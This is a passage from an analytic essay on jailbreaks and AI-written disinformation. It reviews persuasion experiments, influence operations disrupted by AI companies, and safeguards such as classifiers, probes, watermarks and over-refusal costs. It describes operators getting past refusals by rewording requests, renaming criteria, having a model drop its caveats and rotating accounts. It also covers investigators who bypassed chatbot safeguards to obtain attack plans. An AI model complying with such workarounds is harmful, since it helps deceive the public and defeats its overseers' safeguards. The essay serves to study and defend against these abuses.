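*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, language models tried to persuade people to adopt a position on a political issue. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with a prompt that asked for facts and evidence, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the increase in inaccurate claims was small, this result is weak evidence of how persuasive a wholly false story would be.

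The number of checkable claims mattered more, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no further difference. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. A propagandist therefore has a reason to ask for many specific details, and invented ones may persuade as well as real ones.

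These results concern opinions on public policy, where people can reasonably disagree. Whether the water in Tarnwick is poisoned is a question of fact, which readers might check or ask a neighbour about. They might also stop drinking the water as a precaution, even if they don't fully believe the report.

### Rewording one text many times

Posting the same text from hundreds of accounts is an old tactic that platforms detect easily and penalise. In a 2025 report, VIGINUM, the French state service that monitors foreign digital interference, explained that generative AI can help operators avoid this by producing many versions of a text with small changes in wording. It can also translate the text well enough to hide the operator's foreign origin.

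Rewording also lets one successful jailbreak produce many texts. Claude 4 Sonnet's score in the NATO centre's tests works out to about 17 tries per false article. If other software then turned one article into 50 versions, that would be about one try for every three versions. The software might be another chatbot, which could process the request as ordinary editing.

In practice, many operators reword badly or not at all. The network of 70 sites drew attention on 11 September 2025, when its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operator had adjusted the tone for different regions, but the articles were still recognisably the same. VIGINUM also cites a network on X, found by the security company CyberCX in 2024, whose posts began with "As an AI language model". Chatbots at the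 time often opened refusals and disclaimers this way, and the operators had apparently left the phrase in.

VIGINUM's software D3lta converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for pairs that are unusually close. It can find reworded and translated copies as well as exact ones, so better rewording would not make the copies untraceable. An operator could defeat it by changing what the messages mean, but the messages would then no longer spread the same story.

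### How quickly a false story goes stale

The Tarnwick report is most useful before the water company publishes its test results. A week later, most residents will have drunk the water without falling ill, and the report will persuade few of them, even though it is still as easy to copy.

Many false stories depend on timing in this way. The EEAS (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, analysed 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. Specific events, especially breaking news and elections, triggered nearly half of them. An operator who wants to exploit each new event needs new text every time. Fixing a jailbreak therefore protects against future stories, even though it can't withdraw those already written.

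Other claims last longer because they concern a long-running dispute, such as whether a minority is dangerous or an election system is rigged. A text about one of these subjects might remain useful for years, with a few names and dates changed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation that contributed to VIGINUM's report, compares each day's public statements with earlier fact-checks to find false claims that have returned in new words.

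### Persuasion by a page and by a conversation

Someone reading a copied text can't get answers from the model that wrote it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the difference this makes by having some people read a 200-word persuasive message and others talk to the model that had written it. The conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the written message alone moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of the conversation.

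That is a large effect for 200 words, but the participants were paid to take part. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, between 36% and 42% of their effect remained. This doesn't show how long the effect of a written message lasts.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. This gives reason to doubt that separate versions of the Tarnwick report for pensioners and young parents would be much more persuasive, though they might still help an operator avoid posting duplicates.

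Later experiments suggest why conversation has an advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them, but the AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. On average, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and started almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

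The researchers then limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed. Its effect became indistinguishable from that of debaters who had practised against it (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come largely from how much relevant information it can supply during a conversation.

A saved article cannot add detail when a reader raises a doubt. It can still be long and detailed, so it might keep some of the advantage, but these experiments tested only conversations. They give no reason to expect a chatbot's false report to persuade readers better than a skilled propagandist's.

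### Finding readers

Participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them, but a false report online competes for attention. Suppose the Tarnwick report appears in the feeds of 10,000 people, 1% of them read it, and it moves each reader by 7 points. The average shift across all 10,000 is 0.07 points. Making the text 50% more persuasive would raise this to about 0.11 points, while getting 10% of them to read it would raise it to 0.7 points.

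Field evidence suggests that distribution is the harder problem. VIGINUM repeatedly saw networks of fake accounts post text that AI had very probably written, including around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris. It linked these networks to Spamouflage, an influence operation that favours the Chinese Communist Party. They posted heavily but got very little engagement, partly because the accounts had few followers. VIGINUM concluded that reaching new audiences remained the main obstacle and that AI had not yet removed it.

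The EEAS likewise reported low organic engagement with AI-made material in 2025, and much of that material was of poor quality. Among the operations Anthropic disrupted, those with the widest real reach used state media that already had an audience. For example, a pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic broadcast its material daily on a local FM radio station.

Views and likes are an incomplete measure of a campaign's effect, however. VIGINUM notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure that effect, and that such counts reveal little about long-term effects. Readers can also find a text long after it is published. The network of 70 sites designed its articles to rise in search results. VIGINUM cites research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that some chatbots used sites from a pro-Russian network as sources for their answers. A page that almost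 nobody visits could therefore reach people through a chatbot.

### What investigators have documented

Of the 540 incidents in the EEAS data, 147 (27%) involved AI, compared with 41 in 2024. The EEAS describes its data as a selective sample, so the rise may partly reflect where its analysts looked. The 147 incidents also include synthetic images, audio and video, so they are not a count of texts by language models. The EEAS describes operators using AI to write posts and articles and to rephrase and translate existing material. It does not mention jailbreaks in its overview of these uses.

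Anthropic had a closer view because it could see the requests. Its September report covers nine influence cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, six of which are in the table.

| Operation | Use of Claude | Refusals or workarounds described |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites | Writing and slanting articles | None |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Building tools for fake accounts, rewriting news, inventing dossiers | Claude refused some requests, and the operator negotiated milder wording |
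| Pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Writing scripts, posts and staff assessments | Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to anonymous sources |
| Russian state-media desks | Writing articles and broadcast copy | Claude marked claims as unverified, and one operator told it to drop the caveats |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Writing headlines and stories in batches | None |
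| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Writing and polishing posts in batches of 50 | None |

The network of 70 sites also had about 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake accounts that commented on its posts. Anthropic traced the network to a digital advertising agency in France that seemed to change its politics to suit its customers. The operator's software sent Claude requests with a fixed output format and length, and sometimes had it rewrite the same story with opposite political slants. Anthropic found little engagement from real readers and did not describe a jailbreak.

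The Malaysian case comes closest to a jailbreak. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, and the operator responded to refusals with indirect reformulation, rewording requests while pursuing the same aim. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude wrote after each change, so it is unclear whether the operator obtained the content Claude had refused to produce. In the Central African case, Claude objected to political criteria in a scheme for scoring staff, and the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scheme. The method is similar, but Anthropic describes Claude's objection as a warning, not a refusal.

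In the Russian state-media case, the operator had Claude remove the warnings from a text. Anyone could have deleted them by hand, so Claude's compliance saved only a little editing.

The Bangladeshi operator did not need to hide the purpose of the work from colleagues, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A program requested 15 headlines and three detailed stories at a time, and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in total. Anthropic describes no refusal, so this case looks more like a gap in the safeguards than a jailbreak.

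OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. They asked ChatGPT for social media posts and comments, mostly in English, and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI reports no jailbreak or refusal.

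The institute's website used the simpler method of copying articles. Of 36 that OpenAI sampled, 34 had been published elsewhere, and the website credited some of these to the wrong author. The operation's social media posts typically got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI thought the credible-looking institution mattered more than the audience the operation had reached so far.

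These sources therefore document a good deal of AI use but very little jailbreaking. That doesn't prove jailbreaks are rare in influence operations. The EEAS works mainly from published content, which rarely shows how the operator obtained it. Anthropic and OpenAI can see requests on their own services, but they publish only selected cases and may leave out methods that others could copy. An operator who jailbreaks a model skilfully may also be harder to catch.

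### Could operators manage without jailbreaks?

Jailbreaks may add little to the supply of disinformation if operators can get the same text in other ways. Strong evidence supports this objection.

The eight models from 2024 that Leite and colleagues tested usually wrote false news when asked directly. Newer models may refuse more often, but an operator can choose the most compliant model.

Operators can also run a model that nobody else controls. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, writing in VIGINUM's report, says hostile actors use open-source models to get around restrictions. The abliterated model in the NATO centre's tests wrote misinformation for most prompts. Such a model can be small and still be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would persuade people, then used it to choose among Llama 3.1 8B's replies. This raised the small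 model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Innocent-looking requests are another substitute for jailbreaking. The Kenyan operator decided on the political message first and often gave Claude drafted posts. Claude mainly made them sound natural and produced them in volume. The operator used the same method to advertise shops. A request to make a post sound less formal gives the model little reason to refuse, whether the post is about electricity prices or shoes.

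The objection weakens the claim that jailbreaks are an important cause of disinformation, but not the argument that the text is reusable, since a false report from an open-weight model is just as easy to copy. It also limits how much effort rewording saves, because an operator who already has an unrestricted model to make 50 versions of the Tarnwick report could probably have used it to write the first one.

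Some operators went to considerable trouble to keep using commercial models. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, Iranian operators used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, and the Malaysian operator kept negotiating after refusals. They would have had less reason to do this if a free open-weight model had been as good and as convenient.

Their persistence may have other explanations, though. Several of these operators also used Claude to plan campaigns or build software, which a small model may not do as well. They may also have stayed out of habit. The companies' reports can't show how many others switched to an open-weight model, because a developer can't see what people do with a copy on their own computer.

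The benefit of a jailbreak probably depends on the user. Someone who wants a single false report about Tarnwick could write it by hand in an hour. An organisation that wants thousands of articles would save much more labour, but it also has the strongest reason to set up its own model. A jailbreak may matter most to people between these extremes, such as someone without technical skills who wants dozens of posts in a language they write badly. It may also matter more for material that commercial models refuse consistently, such as false accusations against named people.

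### Measuring what a jailbreak adds

Attack success rates can't settle the question, because they show how often a jailbreak works and not what the user would have done without it. Nikolić and colleagues make a related point about harmful information in general, which people might also find through an internet search. A direct test would give the same writing task to randomly assigned groups with different tools:

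- a search engine and no language model;
- a commercial model, with ordinary requests only;
- an open-weight or abliterated model;
- a commercial model, with jailbreaks allowed.

Each participant would write false news about an invented town. The researchers would keep the texts off the internet and record the time and money spent on each usable article. Other volunteers would rate the articles' credibility without knowing how the writers had made them, and would learn afterwards that the stories were false.

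A jailbreak's added contribution is the difference in output between the jailbreak group and the best of the other groups. Suppose people with jailbreaks produce ten usable articles an hour, people with an open-weight model nine, people making ordinary requests eight, and people with only a search engine one. The jailbreak then adds one article an hour. Comparing it with the search-engine group alone would put the gain at nine, but most of that gain comes from having any language model.

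Researchers could separately measure the jailbreak tax on false news by comparing articles from a jailbroken commercial model with articles from a version of the same model without safety training. Nikolić and colleagues have asked leading developers to give researchers access to such versions. If the jailbroken articles were clearly worse, an open-weight model might be the better tool for writing false news, even if it were less capable overall.

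Experiments can't show what real operators do, so developers would also have to report more about the cases they find. For each operation, they could state how many requests the model refused, whether a changed request then got the same content, and whether the operator published it. They could also compare an operation's output before and after they fix a jailbreak. If its sites kept publishing at the same rate with text from another model, the jailbreak had added little. If output fell and stayed low, the operator had probably depended on the jailbreak.

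## Safeguards before, during and after the answer

Developers can act against the Tarnwick report before anyone asks for it, while the chatbot is writing it, or after the user has a copy. They mostly control the first two kinds of safeguard, but the third also depends on platforms, website hosts and lawmakers.

### Before the answer

The most direct remedy for mismatched generalisation is to train on reframed requests. The developer takes a request the model already refuses, restates it in other languages, grammatical forms and fictional settings, and trains the model to refuse those versions too. This suits role-play and indirect reformulation, which both change how a single request looks. Klerings and colleagues' experiment with varied grammar shows that it can work, although their model then became worse at refusing requests in the usual form. This training can't cover a framing nobody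 has thought of. It also needs to include harmless requests in the same framings, or the model may learn to refuse fiction in general.

A second remedy targets shallow safety alignment. Qi and colleagues proposed training on replies that begin to answer a harmful request and then turn into refusals. A model trained this way might write the opening of the Tarnwick report and then stop, though the user may already have seen the headline. This training could help against all four classes, especially mixed and chained instructions, where the forbidden part comes late.

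Developers can also train a model to reason about its rules before it answers. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, the model learns to recall the relevant part of a written policy and apply it to the request. This should help most with substitute tasks and contradictory instructions, because the model can work out that a school worksheet would contain a publishable false report. But reasoning can't establish whether the water in Tarnwick is safe. A correct conclusion also doesn't guarantee a refusal, since Yin and colleagues found models whose likelihood of refusing dropped sharply just before the answer.

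Finally, developers can train a model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. Suppose a newspaper tells its chatbot to write emergency news only from notices the newsroom supplied. A user's claim that a "developer mode" has lifted this rule should have no effect. Ranking is mainly useful against role-play and contradictory rules. It doesn't help if the operator never wrote a relevant instruction, and it helps little against a reworded request that seems to comply with one.

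Training alone has not been enough to stop jailbreaks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no protection beyond its training, on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts that included versions of the most effective known attacks. The model blocked only 14%. That was a 2024 model facing attacks chosen for their strength, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that current training methods are not robust enough. Anthropic and Google have therefore added separate classifiers.

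### During the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checked the reply as the model wrote it, so it could stop the reply partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

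Screening the output is a natural defence against role-play, because a forbidden text looks much the same whichever character supposedly wrote it. But the first system checked the two sides of a conversation separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who exploited this by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the request. Two of these attacks also made the model less capable, lowering Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, another case of the jailbreak tax.

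Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the reply in the context of the whole conversation. Anthropic then reduced the computation the system needed in two steps. Paid testers attacked each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

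| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already calculated. At each token, the software multiplies the model's internal numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. It uses a running average of these scores, so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to a second classifier, and the system then combines the two results:

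final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. With a blocking threshold of 1, the reply would continue because the classifier's negative score brings the total below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, whereas even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

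The cost savings are much better established than the gain in security. The newer system had one serious attack in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one, but if the two were equally secure, the newer one would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between versions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that got it to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail, but experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and much effort.

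The size of the improvement in false refusals depends on which version of the older system is used for comparison. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the version in the table flagged only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the new system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the share of harmless requests it would have blocked could be lower.

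Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that passed uncertain cases to a language model could beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their error rates combine missed attacks and false alarms in a weighted mixture, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's. The probes they studied screened only the user's input and did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

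To handle mixed instructions, Kramár and colleagues at Google had one probe use its highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so the harmless jobs in the town newsletter would not dilute the score of the false report. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its first stage screens for dangerous topics such as biology, while Anthropic's screens for jailbreaks.

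Of these safeguards, a judge that reviews the whole conversation is best able to catch chained instructions, unless the user has spread the steps over separate sessions. It will still miss some attacks, as GPT-5 did in the Sapienza test.

These results cover weapons and cyberattacks, and extending them to disinformation would take more than a new list of rules. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that probes for each additional kind of harm need their own training data, clear policies and tests. A classifier can learn to recognize instructions for making a nerve agent, but it could catch the Tarnwick report only if the conversation revealed that the story was false.

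Anthropic told SecurityWeek that getting past a model's refusals does not disable its separate classifiers. These still offer protection on the subjects they cover, but on other subjects the model's refusal may be the only safeguard.

### Known prompts and persistent people

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions, and then added eight defences, separately and together. Chouldechova and colleagues later criticised the questions because some of them broke no rule. The table gives average success rates for some of the attacks.

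| Attack | No added defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written persona prompt | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Two hand-written "developer mode" prompts | 43% each | 0% | 0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| Harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| Automated rewriting, two methods | 64% and 65% | 56% and 59% | 16% and 19% |

Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects jailbreak prompts, completely blocked the three hand-written prompts but did little against the synonyms or the automated rewriting. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that prompts built on a fixed text resemble one another and differ from ordinary messages, while the rewritten ones are varied and read naturally. Reminding the model to behave responsibly lowered attack success rates by only 3 to 9 percentage points.

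Hand-written attacks therefore often succeeded against undefended models and were easy to block. But plain questions already got forbidden answers 42% of the time on average, so two of the three attack prompts added almost nothing, and on the Llama 3 models all three did far worse than plain questions. The attacks made more difference for disinformation, where the models answered only 8% of plain requests but 49% under attack. Jailbreaking contributed much less in Leite and colleagues' tests, where most models wrote false news when simply asked.

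Chu and colleagues took the three hand-written prompts unchanged from the most popular on the Jailbreak Chat website, so their finding is about published prompts that people reuse rather than everything a person might write. None of the 17 attacks used more than one turn of conversation, so the study leaves out most chained instructions.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested what people who adapt to safeguards can get from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators obtained plans for a mass-casualty bombing from two of the chatbots and for an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. Each plan took less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account,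 but the investigators got around them each time with what the GAO calls common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) dates the tests to May and reports that one chatbot locked the investigators' account only after giving them the information. The companies objected that the GAO had no control group to show what a search engine would have provided, and said they had since strengthened their safeguards. The first objection is valid and limits what the tests can show about added danger, but it doesn't weaken the finding that the safeguards failed.

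The GAO withheld its methods, so nobody can tell whether Prompt-Guard would have stopped them. The two studies are still compatible, because a filter can make every copied prompt useless and yet fail against someone who spends an afternoon rewording requests. Li and colleagues' testers similarly beat defences that had held up against automated attacks. The GAO's results don't contradict Anthropic's figures either, since those concern unconventional weapons and the GAO's scenarios involved ordinary explosives, firearms and a drone. The GAO's tests can't be used to calculate a success rate or rank the companies, because they had one scenario per chatbot and no count of attempts. The tests also didn't cover disinformation, which takes less expertise to produce and to judge.

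*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans hearings on AI risks in January 2027.

### After the answer

Once a user has saved a copy of the Tarnwick report, only safeguards that check the published text or the accounts spreading it can affect that copy. These safeguards don't depend on how the user obtained the text, so they apply equally to all four classes of jailbreak. Some also work on text from open-weight models.

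Account bans can only limit new text. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI banned ChatGPT users who appeared to have links to Chinese government entities and were using it to do online research and profile targets. A ban works only until the user opens another account, and the operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

Threat reports let website hosts and platforms act on copies of a model's output that the developer can't remove. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the US government its threat reports before publication and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

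Companies also have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Its first test is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. The scale doesn't cover disinformation, but under the same test a jailbreak that produces ordinary false news would probably get a low rating, because open-weight models can write it too.

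#### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds while the model writes. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into new "green" and "red" halves at every step, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

Suppose the Tarnwick report is 200 tokens long. Without a watermark, about 100 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the watermarked report has 140 green tokens, its count is 40/7.1, or about 5.7, standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high.

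Suppose the user then has another program reword the report, and only a quarter of the 200 tokens keep the pattern. The expected number of green tokens is 50 × 0.7 + 150 × 0.5 = 110, just 1.4 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. About 8% of unmarked texts would score at least as high, so the result is useless as evidence. Changing one word can also spoil the pattern at the next word, because which tokens count as green depends on the token before.

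The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. Four times as much text, reworded to the same degree, would double the score to 2.8 standard deviations, so a platform might still identify a large batch of articles from one source. Translation would usually destroy the watermark, and a user who runs an open-weight model can switch it off.

Even a perfect watermark would show only that a chatbot wrote the text. If a water company used the same chatbot to draft a genuine warning, that warning would carry the same mark.

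#### Labels required by law

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of text generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Under the same article, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

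Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to mark output in machine-readable form, so their deadline for this may be later.

The duty on publishers will mostly affect people who obey the law. Someone deliberately spreading a false report has no reason to label it, and a fake news site can invent an editor. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia warn that visible labels could make AI-written material seem normal instead of suspect. Readers might also come to trust anything without a label.

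#### Coordinated accounts

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia recommend that platforms look for coordination before they judge content. A platform can check whether 300 accounts opened in the same week and posted versions of the Tarnwick report within three minutes of each other. Rewording the report doesn't change when the accounts opened or posted, and the platform doesn't need to know whether the water is safe or who wrote the text. It can then limit the whole network instead of removing posts one by one.

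They recommend this but don't test it. Coordination detection could raise false alarms, since residents passing on a real warning from the town council would also post similar messages within minutes. Account age and signs of shared control would help to distinguish these residents from a coordinated campaign. Coordination detection also misses a false report that appears on a single website, or that one real person posts to a large following.

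### The cost of wrong refusals

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of a million legitimate requests stops 10,000 of them. At 0.38% it stops 3,800, and at 0.05% it stops 500.

The people running the filter need to know what share of its alarms are right. Suppose the million legitimate requests arrive with 1,000 attempts to produce disinformation, and the filter catches 90% of those attempts. At a 1% error rate, it correctly blocks 900 requests and wrongly blocks 10,000, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. At 0.05%, about 64% are. Adding more filters doesn't solve this, because their errors accumulate. If eight filters each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests and their errors are independent, together they block 7.7%. Chu and colleagues measured only how well their eight defences stopped attacks, so the defences behind the near-zero attack success rates in their last column may also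 have blocked many legitimate requests.

Safeguards are more likely to wrongly refuse legitimate requests that contain the words, claims or form of false news. For example, a fact-checker might paste in the Tarnwick report and ask which claims to verify, a satirist might want an absurd headline about the water company, and a local journalist might have a real contamination story to write.

Suppose 20,000 of the million legitimate requests are of this kind, and the filter wrongly blocks 40% of them but only 0.2% of the rest. It blocks 8,000 requests from the first group and 1,960 from the second. The overall error rate is still about 1%, but journalists, satirists and fact-checkers, who sent 2% of the requests, receive 80% of the wrong refusals. Some of them would be trying to correct the false story that the filter is meant to prevent.

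Safeguards can also block many harmless questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the safeguard. Yet more than 95% of sessions never triggered one, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Both can be true because most people don't ask about biology. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%.

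Many of these wrong refusals were intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still produces nothing dangerous. A new classifier it trained in June to stop one reported cybersecurity technique blocked that technique over 99% of the time but also flagged routine coding requests more often. A safety margin around disinformation would mostly block requests for journalism, satire and fact-checking.

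Anthropic sends blocked requests to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. This makes sense for biology, where the danger lies in expertise that the weaker model lacks. It would offer little protection against false news, which a weaker model can write well.

AI companies could also loosen safeguards for verified professionals, as Anthropic now does for life scientists. For a similar scheme for journalists, a company would have to decide who counts as a journalist. The scheme could easily exclude freelancers and volunteer fact-checkers, who may be the only people reporting on a place like Tarnwick.
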